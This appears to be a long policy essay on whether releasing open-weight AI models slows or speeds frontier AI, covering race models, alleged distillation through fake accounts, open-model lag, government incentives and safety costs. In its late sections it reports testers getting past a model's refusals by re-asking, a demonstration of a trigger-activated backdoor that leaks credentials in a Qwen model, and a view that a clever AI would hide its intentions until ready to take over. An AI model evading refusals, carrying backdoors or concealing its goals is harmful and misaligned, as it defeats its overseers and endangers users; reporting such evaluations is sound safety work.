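*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) describes mathematically how a developer chooses between releasing its AI model openly and keeping it closed. Each developer has a position, a number for the scientific progress it would reach on its own. A developer that opens its model moves up by δ, because outsiders fix faults, suggest improvements and become more eager to work for it. Each rival moves up by Δ, which can differ between rivals, because it can study the released model and build on it.

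Write *d* for a developer's own position, and let *a* be 1 if a developer opens and 0 if it doesn't. The position of developer *i* is then

*d*ᵢ + δᵢ*a*ᵢ + the sum of Δⱼᵢ*a*ⱼ over all its rivals *j*.

The race is winner-takes-all, so a developer wants the largest possible lead over its best rival, or the smallest possible deficit. Opening a model helps the developer if its own gain, δ, is larger than the amount by which the release raises the best rival's position. If one rival learns much more from the release than another, it may become the new best rival.

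Suppose there are three developers with these invented numbers:

| Developer | Position if all stay closed | Own gain from opening (δ) | Gain to A (Δ) | Gain to B (Δ) | Gain to C (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | – | 8 | 20 |
| B | 90 | 5 | 3 | – | 15 |
| C | 60 | 5 | 1 | 3 | – |

If A opens alone, it rises to 105 and B rises to 98. A's lead shrinks from 10 to 7, so A stays closed. If C opens alone, it rises to 65 and A to 101, which cuts C's deficit from 40 to 36. B would also gain by opening, but less than C, cutting its deficit from 10 to 8. So B and C open while A stays closed, and none of them can do better by switching alone. A is then at 104, B at 98 and C at 80.

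As Mladenovic and colleagues point out, developers far behind have the most reason to open their models, because they get outside help and the leaders can learn little from them. This fits the situation in 2026, when Moonshot and Z.ai publish their best models and OpenAI and Anthropic do not. But it is weak support for their model, because a developer that is behind also loses fewer sales by publishing, which Habibi uses to explain much the same pattern.

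In the example, A reaches 104 instead of 100, so the two releases have moved the frontier forward. Mladenovic and colleagues measure social benefit by total scientific progress, so they would welcome this, but anyone trying to slow AI down would want to avoid it. The real gain may be smaller, because the model adds up what A learns from each release as if the two had nothing in common. If B and C publish the same trick, the model counts it twice, even though A learns it only once.

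### Adding the revenue that rivals lose

The model has no prices, revenue or research budgets. In it, a release affects rivals only through what they learn, so no release can slow them down, whatever numbers go into the table. The model therefore can't test the argument for the giveaway strategy, but it is easy to extend because the mathematics also works when Δ is negative.

Let *L* be the progress a rival loses because a release reduces the revenue it can spend on research. The rival's position changes by Δ − *L*. Suppose C's release teaches A something worth 1 point but costs A revenue that would have funded 4 points of progress. A ends at 97, and the frontier is 3 points lower than if C had stayed closed. C's incentive to open also doubles, because its deficit falls from 40 to 32, rather than to 36 as it would if A lost no revenue.

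C's release slows the frontier if A loses more than 1 point of progress through lost revenue. Even that small loss may not occur, because *L* can be zero when revenue falls, as it was for the company facing a $75 free model in the running example. A company with plenty of cash or willing investors could also replace the lost revenue. If the escape effect leads A to spend more on research, *L* is negative, and the release speeds A up in two ways.

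A developer that releases its model may also lose revenue, and that loss must be subtracted from δ. Suppose A publishes its model and loses sales that would have paid for 10 points of progress. A ends at 95. B gains 8 points by learning from the release and, if it loses no revenue, ends at 98. A has given up the lead to make the frontier only 2 points lower than if everyone had stayed closed.

### Distillation through fake accounts

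In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

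MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. They concentrated on what Claude did best, such as programming and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude mark answers against set criteria and write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A follower can evidently start learning from a new closed model almost as soon as it goes on sale.

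A second report followed in September. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reported that Moonshot had allegedly passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic believed Moonshot then trained on those answers. Moonshot declined to comment. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* put Moonshot's total at more than 23 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic also alleged that SenseTime had trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. If so, banning accounts would not be enough, since one customer can sell the same answers to several developers.

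These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused and supports the American limits on chip exports that its claims help to justify. Anthropic matched account data to the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff, and other companies confirmed some of what it saw. This is reasonable evidence that the exchanges took place, but it doesn't show how much they improved anyone's models.

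The claim about Kimi K3 is harder to assess. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. IDC cautions that two models can behave alike even if neither was copied from the other.

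The dates suggest that Fable 5's answers could have shaped only the last stages of K3's training. Apart from a short period in June, Fable 5 was on sale only from 1 July, about two weeks before Moonshot announced K3, which left little time to collect answers and train on them. Claude Opus had been available for much longer, and most of the customer requests that Moonshot allegedly passed on went to Opus models. In either case, Moonshot still had to pretrain a 2.8-trillion-parameter model itself.

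If followers can already learn this much from closed models, an open release adds less to what they know. Each release would help them more if closed developers managed to stop them from learning this way, because published weights would then be one of the few strong sources left. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to punish foreign developers that train on Western models' outputs on a large scale, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models*. The American government has taken a similar position, accusing Moonshot of distillation while defending open weights (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

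### How much copying saves

A spillover narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI examined whether copying could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing, which is roughly what many Chinese and open-model developers face. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Distillation gave followers the most help. DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a difficult mathematics test. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6 per cent, a 7-billion one 55.5 and a 1.5-billion one 28.9. A small model can therefore acquire much of a larger one's ability on a particular kind of problem, but the smaller it is, the less it acquires. The savings in computing also varied widely between tests. Epoch AI guessed that distillation could reduce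 the computing needed several-fold across a broad range of work, though not tenfold. If it cuts the computing a follower needs by two-thirds, a tenfold disadvantage becomes a little over threefold.

Copying methods can also be quick. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and some of these took several times less computing to train. Much of the help can come from knowing that an approach works, because a developer that has seen a rival succeed with it can put all its effort into that approach.

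Even so, a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep working in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. They would have little reason to run so many experiments if they could learn everything they needed from rivals.

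### How far open models trail

The open-model lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and the first open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months from January to late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. This method favours open models, because it counts an open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of recalculations with resampled test results. When the open model was required to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average of three months.

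Other measurements give a similar range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on a general index, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on hacking and put it 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. CAISI, an American government body that tests AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The newest figures, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, are at the longer end of the range.

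| Source | What it measured | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | January 2023 – October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | January – May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| yaroslavvb | General index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
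| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The general indexes probably understate how far open models trail closed ones, because they rely mostly on public tests, which developers can practise for. According to *How far behind are open models*, the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Closed developers also sometimes keep their best models to themselves, so outsiders cannot include them in the comparison.

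All these figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes them from the time a follower would need to reach the *present* frontier, which is harder to estimate. On Epoch AI's index, open models were 8 points behind, and the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year. If open models improve at that rate, a rough estimate is that they need about seven months to match today's best closed models.

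A fairly steady lag shows that open models have improved about as fast as closed ones, but not why. Developers of open models may copy the leaders, or they may do similar work with less computing power. Epoch AI thinks the gap in capability has stayed much the same because the gap in computing power has. The lag also doesn't measure how much the leaders learn from open models. If every open release sped up the leaders as well as their rivals, frontier models would arrive sooner, but the lag might not change.

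### Whether the copies move the frontier

Those who favour releasing models have a good reply to much of this. A follower that copies the leaders gains only capabilities the leaders already have, and the first dangerous model will probably come from the frontier. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed developers keep finding more valuable tasks that only their models can do. Epoch AI likewise considers original research the only approach that gives followers a chance of overtaking, since copying and distillation mostly help them catch up.

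Catching up makes overtaking easier, because a developer that spends less on repeating old work has more left for new ideas. DeepSeek has already invented methods that others adopted. A follower with a useful model can also earn money from it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM 5.3 and K3 can handle many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. Their developers can spend that income on more computing power.

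Another reply is that leading developers learn little from a release by a developer behind them, which is mostly true of the weights. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as Ji and Pedone reported, so Anthropic and OpenAI would gain nothing by building on it. But leaders can learn from published methods, because a developer that is behind overall can still know a cheaper way to do something. A method that cuts training costs by a fifth saves $100 million on a $500 million run and $1 billion on a $5 billion one. Leaders do larger training runs, so they could gain more from a follower's paper than the follower does.

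Giving away a model that leaders learn little from probably doesn't slow them much either. To discourage training, the model would have to be better than the one a leader is selling, and a model that good is more likely to contain something new. This problem has a partial solution, because leaders' research runs ahead of their products. Suppose a leader sells an $80 model and has nearly finished a $100 one when somebody publishes a $90 model. The leader's researchers may learn nothing from it, but the leader's income still falls. But by then the leader has paid for the $100 model, so the release can only discourage it from training the next one.

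Followers would learn a great deal from the release. Suppose the $90 model arrives earlier and persuades the leader to cancel its $5 billion run. A follower could start from the published weights and might build the abandoned $100 model for $1 billion. If it could sell to the same million customers, it would take in $3.65 billion a year, so the model would get built anyway. The follower might hold back if it expected several others to build one too, since they would undercut one another until none could recover its costs. Otherwise, the release would prevent the next model from being built only if it made that model unprofitable even for a company starting from the free one.

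## Rivals that do not depend on profit

A government may pay for a model that would lose a company money, because it wants the model for its army, spies or scientists and doesn't need to sell it. In the running example, a free $90 model made a $5 billion training run unprofitable. A defence ministry would still order the run if it thought having the better model instead of the free one was worth $6 billion.

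A state can also protect a company from rivals' low prices by lending it money, buying its services or giving it cheap electricity. Some private developers have similar protection. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem but that the American ban on advanced chips was. Lower prices for model access would have done little to slow such a developer.

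### How a free model can draw a government in

The 2024 analysis treats every developer as a business. A commenter on *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* agreed that open models probably reduce the profit from racing, but thought they could give governments more reason to race. In the commenter's hypothetical example, the Chinese government decides it is too far behind to catch up and spends its money on other ways to cope with another country's AI. Then somebody releases an open model. Chinese researchers learn from it and get close to the frontier, so the government spends much more on AI research.

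Suppose a government thinks that falling permanently behind would cost it $500 billion. Starting from very little, it could spend $100 billion on a programme with a 5 per cent chance of keeping up. That chance is worth only $25 billion, less than the programme costs, so the government doesn't start it. If a published model cuts the cost to $60 billion and raises the chance to 30 per cent, the programme is worth $150 billion and the government goes ahead.

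The analyst replied that a company that was behind could reason the same way. The commenter answered that the release would also cut the company's profit, which matters much less to a government. A government might instead believe that the first country to get far enough ahead could defeat all the others economically or militarily. On this view, a release can worry the leading country too. If its officials think they need a twelve-month lead, and a published model cuts their lead from ten months to five, they may spend more to regain the lost months.

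However, *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a forum post, argues that a country that can easily steal the winner's weights has less to fear from losing, and that the winner has less to gain because its lead won't last. Publishing the weights would have the same effect. If the government in the example expected to get the leader's best model a few months late, losing might cost it $100 billion instead of $500 billion. A 30 per cent chance of avoiding that loss would be worth $30 billion, so the $60 billion programme would no longer be worth funding.

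These arguments apply to different kinds of release. A government's researchers can learn a lot from a model released by a developer behind the frontier, but the release doesn't assure the government that it will get the leaders' future models. Only a leader that published everything could offer that assurance, and other governments would have good reason to doubt it, because the leader's own government would probably stop it from publishing its models if they became decisive in war.

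### What rivals know about one another

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

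A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, and at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

The result depends on what the teams know. The table shows what the paper's formulas give for a maximum capability of 2, at which skill matters more than cutting corners.

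| What teams know | Chance of disaster: two teams | Three teams | Two teams, half the enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 50% | 19% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% | 23% |

In the model, disaster is always least likely when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Teams that know everyone's capability can be more dangerous than teams that know only their own, but they can also be safer when skill matters little and enmity is low. Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

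When every team's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.6 ahead of a bitter rival therefore accepts a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If the rival learns enough from a published model to halve that lead, the leader accepts a 70 per cent chance. The risk rises again if the release persuades a third country to join the race.

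The model doesn't include budgets, so it can't show whether a release would make a government spend more. It also adds less about information than it first appears to, because governments can already test closed AI models by buying access. A government mainly learns from published weights what its own researchers can do with a strong model, which is what mattered to the imaginary government that had given up. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also get in the way of trust, which rivals may need in order to agree to slow down.

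### Why Chinese developers publish their models

Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. It still planned to publish the weights. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, explained why in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. American export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips since 2022. Once the weights are public, hosting companies elsewhere can run the model on their own chips and reach customers Moonshot could not serve. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access. Chan thought the chip shortage made openness more attractive but was only part of the reason for it.

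Liang gave a different reason in his 2024 interview. He said open source was more a matter of culture than of business, and that publishing earned DeepSeek respect and helped it attract talented people.

The Chinese government also approves of open models. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" and warned against a new historical injustice in AI. Some American commentators suspect a plan to ruin American developers by "dumping" cheap models on their market, as countries have sometimes done with steel. *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) rejects this, arguing that openness began with private companies that were short of chips and wanted help from researchers abroad. The order of events supports this account, since DeepSeek was publishing models before its founder began attending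 meetings with Chinese leaders. But even if the government did not plan this openness, it can still adopt it as a deliberate policy once officials see that it works.

None of these motives involves slowing AI down. A developer that publishes because it lacks chips would probably publish less if it had more of them. The Chinese state has meanwhile been putting money into AI. In January 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), a few days before DeepSeek released R1, so the fund was not a response to R1's success. In March officials announced a much larger state-backed fund, intended to attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, though it also covers quantum computing and other technologies.

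More direct evidence of a state using a rival country's free model came in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's leading research academy, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama to process military intelligence. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it in China. Within days Meta announced that American defence agencies could use Llama too. The Chinese project shows that soldiers will use free models, but it was small and its model was already out of date, so it doesn't show that Llama led the Chinese government to spend more.

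### How Washington reacted

After R1's release, President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Several agencies and states barred DeepSeek's app from official devices, and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing AI technology from China. In July 2025, however, the White House published an AI plan that supported American open models. The White House said these models had geostrategic value because they could become the standard in business and research around the world, and it called for better access to computing power for start-ups and academics.

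The reaction to K3 was just as divided. The White House had accused Moonshot of copying an American model, and a sanctions bill was moving through Congress. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models would have to meet the same standards as American ones, which the government was still working out. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said his agency regarded Chinese distillation as intellectual property theft. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned that closer scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI's spokesperson said the Chinese advances showed the need for national rules but were not an argument against openness.

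Other companies feared losing access. On 22 July an association of small technology companies wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 start-ups, many of which relied on cheap foreign models. A broader industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed two days later. It grew from 25 signatory companies to more than 270 within two weeks, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and Amazon. OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic, which has its own proposals on open weights, did not sign.

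The letter concedes that modified copies of a published model are hard to trace. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and not to treat ordinary distillation as theft. It also asks them to widen access to computing for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets, software and tests. If Congress agreed, public money would replace some of the income that American developers lose to free models. The signatories argued that the competition would spur innovation, so they did not expect open models to slow American AI.

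Neither government appears to have slowed its country's AI work because of R1 or K3. It is harder to say whether the releases made them go faster, because both were already competing. The day after R1 came out, Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, which its backers must have prepared well beforehand. The clearest effect was political, as each release gave American officials a concrete reason to say that China was close behind, which they used to argue for helping American developers.

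A government can also undo the price effect on which the strategy depends. If the American government banned a free Chinese model worth $90, and the best remaining free model were worth $60, a company with a million American customers would again gain $7.3 billion a year by moving from an $80 model to a $100 one. Shao and Graylin objected that such a ban would make American businesses pay more for AI than their foreign competitors. That cost might deter Congress, but anyone planning to slow American developers with free models has to allow for the possibility that the government may protect those developers.

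### Selling chips to slow a rival's chipmakers

Nvidia and its supporters similarly argue that if Chinese companies can buy good American chips, Huawei will have fewer customers and less money to improve its own chips. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure. He said they had pushed Chinese companies to develop alternatives, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. Two months later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

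The argument works only if imported chips replace Chinese ones. Suppose Chinese developers want a million chips a year and Huawei can make 300,000. If Nvidia sells them 500,000, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China has 800,000 chips instead of 300,000. Huawei would lose sales only if Nvidia sold more than 700,000.

Huawei does seem to have been in that position, because manufacturing limited its output. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. By comparison, analysts had expected Nvidia to sell China about a million H20 chips, a weaker type designed to satisfy the export rules, in 2024. Nvidia reported $17 billion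 of revenue from China in the year to January 2025. Huawei's output kept growing during these years of large American sales.

Nvidia's supporters can reply that Huawei would have grown faster without that competition, and that every programmer who writes for Nvidia's software makes Huawei's chips harder to adopt. The second point is a good one however many chips Huawei can make, but the Chinese government can see it too. After the US allowed H20 sales to resume in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the three months to October. In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. That permission will have little effect if the Chinese government prefers to protect Huawei's market.

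Even if the policy slowed Huawei, it would do so by giving Chinese developers more computing power to train models. That might suit someone who wants American companies to dominate chipmaking, but it would be a poor way to delay dangerous models.

### Nuclear help and nuclear weapons

Governments have a much longer record of supplying rivals and allies with nuclear technology. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that countries share it for peaceful use, an idea known as Atoms for Peace. Over the following decades, suppliers offered reactors, fuel and training, usually in return for a promise not to build weapons. Fuhrmann's later book, as summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, covers American help to Iran from 1957 to 1979, Soviet help to Libya from 1975 to 1986, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq between 1975 and 1981, among other cases. India made the plutonium for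 its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they also faced a military threat. This held even for help that sounds harmless, such as training scientists. The finding resembles the worry about open models, since countries that had received help needed less additional effort to build a weapon, and some went on to build one.

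Countries that already want a bomb may seek help for that reason, so such a correlation is hard to interpret. Four scholars published responses the next year in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). The most detailed later test is *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017). Miller looked at power reactors instead of agreements, partly because more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed a nuclear power agreement but never started building a reactor.

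From 1954 to 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 per cent chance each year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.20 per cent for other countries. If only working reactors are counted, the chance was 0.17 per cent for countries that had one and 0.25 per cent for the rest. After Miller allowed for wealth and industrial capacity, the odds were 40 per cent higher for countries with reactors running or under construction, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Among countries that pursued a bomb after 1954, four of the nine with energy programmes obtained one, as did three of the eight without.

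Miller acknowledges that weapons programmes are too rare for a powerful test. The 0.51 per cent figure represents only about four programmes. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that power reactors have a large effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one. It also doesn't directly refute Fuhrmann, because training and research reactors might spread dangerous knowledge even if power stations don't.

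Miller argues that the link is weak because energy programmes, while making a bomb technically easier, also bring inspectors and foreign spies and give the country something to lose. Thirty-one countries had working nuclear power programmes when Miller wrote, but only twelve produced fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country that buys its fuel abroad risks power cuts if its suppliers catch it building a weapon. Suppliers tightened their terms after India's test. Gibbons (2019) argues in *Supply to Deny* that offering nuclear technology on these terms helped persuade several states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In a policy brief for the Belfer Center, Miller warned that the US was losing this influence as its share of the nuclear market declined.

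The closest parallel to selling chips so that China won't make its own is supplying reactor fuel so that a country won't build its own fuel plant, which could also make material for bombs. The record is mixed. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, found that rewards and threats could work, but that American officials had often put other goals first when it mattered. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) proposed "buying out" allies' fuel-making programmes with large packages of political, economic and military help. Weiss argued that any country even remotely considering a weapon would want its own fuel plant. The countries that suppliers most need to persuade are therefore the least likely to accept such offers. Fuhrmann found that suppliers mostly help allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies, so their experience may be a poor guide to dealing with a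 competitor like China.

### Where models differ from chips and reactors

A published AI model would lack all the restraints that Miller credits with keeping nuclear energy peaceful. A supplier of nuclear fuel keeps its influence because the customer needs more every year or two, and a chipmaker has some influence because its customers want new chips and updated software. The publisher of a model has no such influence, because the model needs no resupply. Inspectors can visit a reactor, but nobody can tell how many copies of a model a government has or what it has trained them to do.

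Publishing a model's weights gives a country more than selling it chips does, because the country can copy the weights but can't copy Nvidia's chips without the factories and machines needed to make them. A company that sells cheap access through an API can withdraw it. Governments therefore have more reason to distrust API access than published weights, since a ministry that relies on a foreign API can lose it overnight.

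Open weights have one advantage over chips and fuel. A country that wants its own model only because it fears losing access to a foreign one can download the weights and keep them. Many smaller countries may be in this position, and free models could save them the cost of large training runs. However, few of those runs would have reached the frontier. The governments that could reach it want to be ahead of their rivals, and a model that their rivals can also download doesn't give them a lead.

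## What the strategy does to safety

Even if free models delayed the first dangerous AI by six months, the delay would help only if people used it well. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, could keep working with the strong models that already exist. An OpenAI employee known online as roon thought in July 2026 that the best of these researchers were making progress ten times as fast as two years before. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, roon expected six months of such work at the current level of capability to produce "a vastly safer world". But chipmakers would also keep making chips. When training became profitable again, a developer could use the extra chips to jump to a much more capable model, with less chance to notice problems on the way.

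A delay bought by giving models away also has costs that a delay agreed between governments would not.

### Weights that nobody can recall

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated the harm from publishing models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, he expected misuse to cause about 100,000 more deaths a year if developers published such models than if they kept them closed behind good safeguards.

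Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a pandemic. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thought published models would raise the yearly chance of something similar by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so to reach his total, the increase would have to be about three times as large or some of the pandemics much deadlier. He called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

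Even so, Greenblatt did not think that people worried about AI takeover should campaign against publishing these models. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30 per cent and expected AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, through takeover and in other ways. Published weights could reduce that danger by helping independent safety researchers and by showing the public what AI can do. In a population of eight billion, lowering the expected deaths from 20 per cent to 19.99875 per cent would save 100,000 lives, enough to offset a year of misuse. But an increase of the same size would double the harm from that misuse, and Greenblatt accepted that published weights might help outsiders make AI more capable. He described a release as "a large tax in blood" in return for an uncertain benefit, and would not campaign for one either.

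The same arithmetic applies to the giveaway strategy, which Greenblatt mentioned only in a footnote, as a speculative benefit. If a delay lowered the expected share of people killed by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 800,000 lives. If a release brought dangerous AI forward, it could cause as many deaths. On his figures, misuse therefore affects expected deaths less than whether a release slows or speeds up frontier AI development.

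Greenblatt's view changes for more capable models. He thought publishing weights would probably be bad once a model could speed up progress in AI methods by perhaps half, or could copy itself and keep running without human help. He also thought publication would be bad if it revealed important new methods that other leading developers did not know. The best closed models of 2026 may be close to the first limit. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic was producing 80 per cent of its code with its own coding tool and that OpenAI had used GPT-5.6 Sol to cut its serving costs by 20 per cent. Neither figure measures how much research sped up, but a developer could no longer assume that a frontier model was safely below that limit.

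There is more direct evidence for hacking than for biology, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier. That lag gives defenders time to prepare before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. The lag was shorter on brief hacking tasks than on a long simulated attack. The safeguards on the open models hardly interfered with AISI's tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

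Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leaders. The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no defenders and a deliberately built-in way to enter, so a well-run company would be a harder target. TechInformed reported that Moonshot has since published the model's weights.

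Microsoft and Nvidia, two of the best-known supporters of open weights, accept that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. Their joint guidance, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), also warns businesses about altered copies of models. In one demonstration, researchers used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in a Qwen model, which then revealed a project's credentials when a particular trigger appeared.

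### Waiting for the first disaster

The blogger Scott Alexander accepts most of these dangers but would not try to ban open weights yet. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that governments neglect a threat until the first shock and then react strongly. He thinks people worried about AI should therefore save their political influence for dangers whose first shock would come too late for governments to respond. He counts AI takeover among these because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win.

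Alexander doesn't include criminal hacking, because he expects governments to act after some billions of dollars of damage, long before the internet collapses. Bioterrorism frightens him more. But the median attack on a list he consulted killed nobody, and AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. He thinks governments would panic and ban everything once an AI-assisted anthrax attack killed two people instead of one. His main doubt is that bioterrorism is rare and AI improves quickly, so there might be no attacks between those two stages, though he expects hacking to alarm governments in the meantime.

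This argument got an early test in late 2026. Nathan Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a closed model known for its hacking ability, had leaked in April. He believed that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, and he saw little public evidence of harm more than a month after its release. "Black October", a rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software, came afterward.

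In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument, but admitted he was nervous and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get victims to open the page.

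By early December, separate AI-assisted attacks had targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The article does not name the models involved, so the attacks may not have involved open-weight models. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. This fits Alexander's prediction that hacking would get politicians' attention, though he expected panic rather than a promise to discuss AI.

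A ban that follows the first shock can stop the next release, but copies of the model that caused the shock will still be in circulation. Waiting for a shock before banning releases therefore works best if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Alexander also relies on closed models staying about six months ahead of open ones, which gives people time to prepare. Someone who seriously pursued the giveaway strategy would eliminate that lead by publishing a model as good as the best closed ones.

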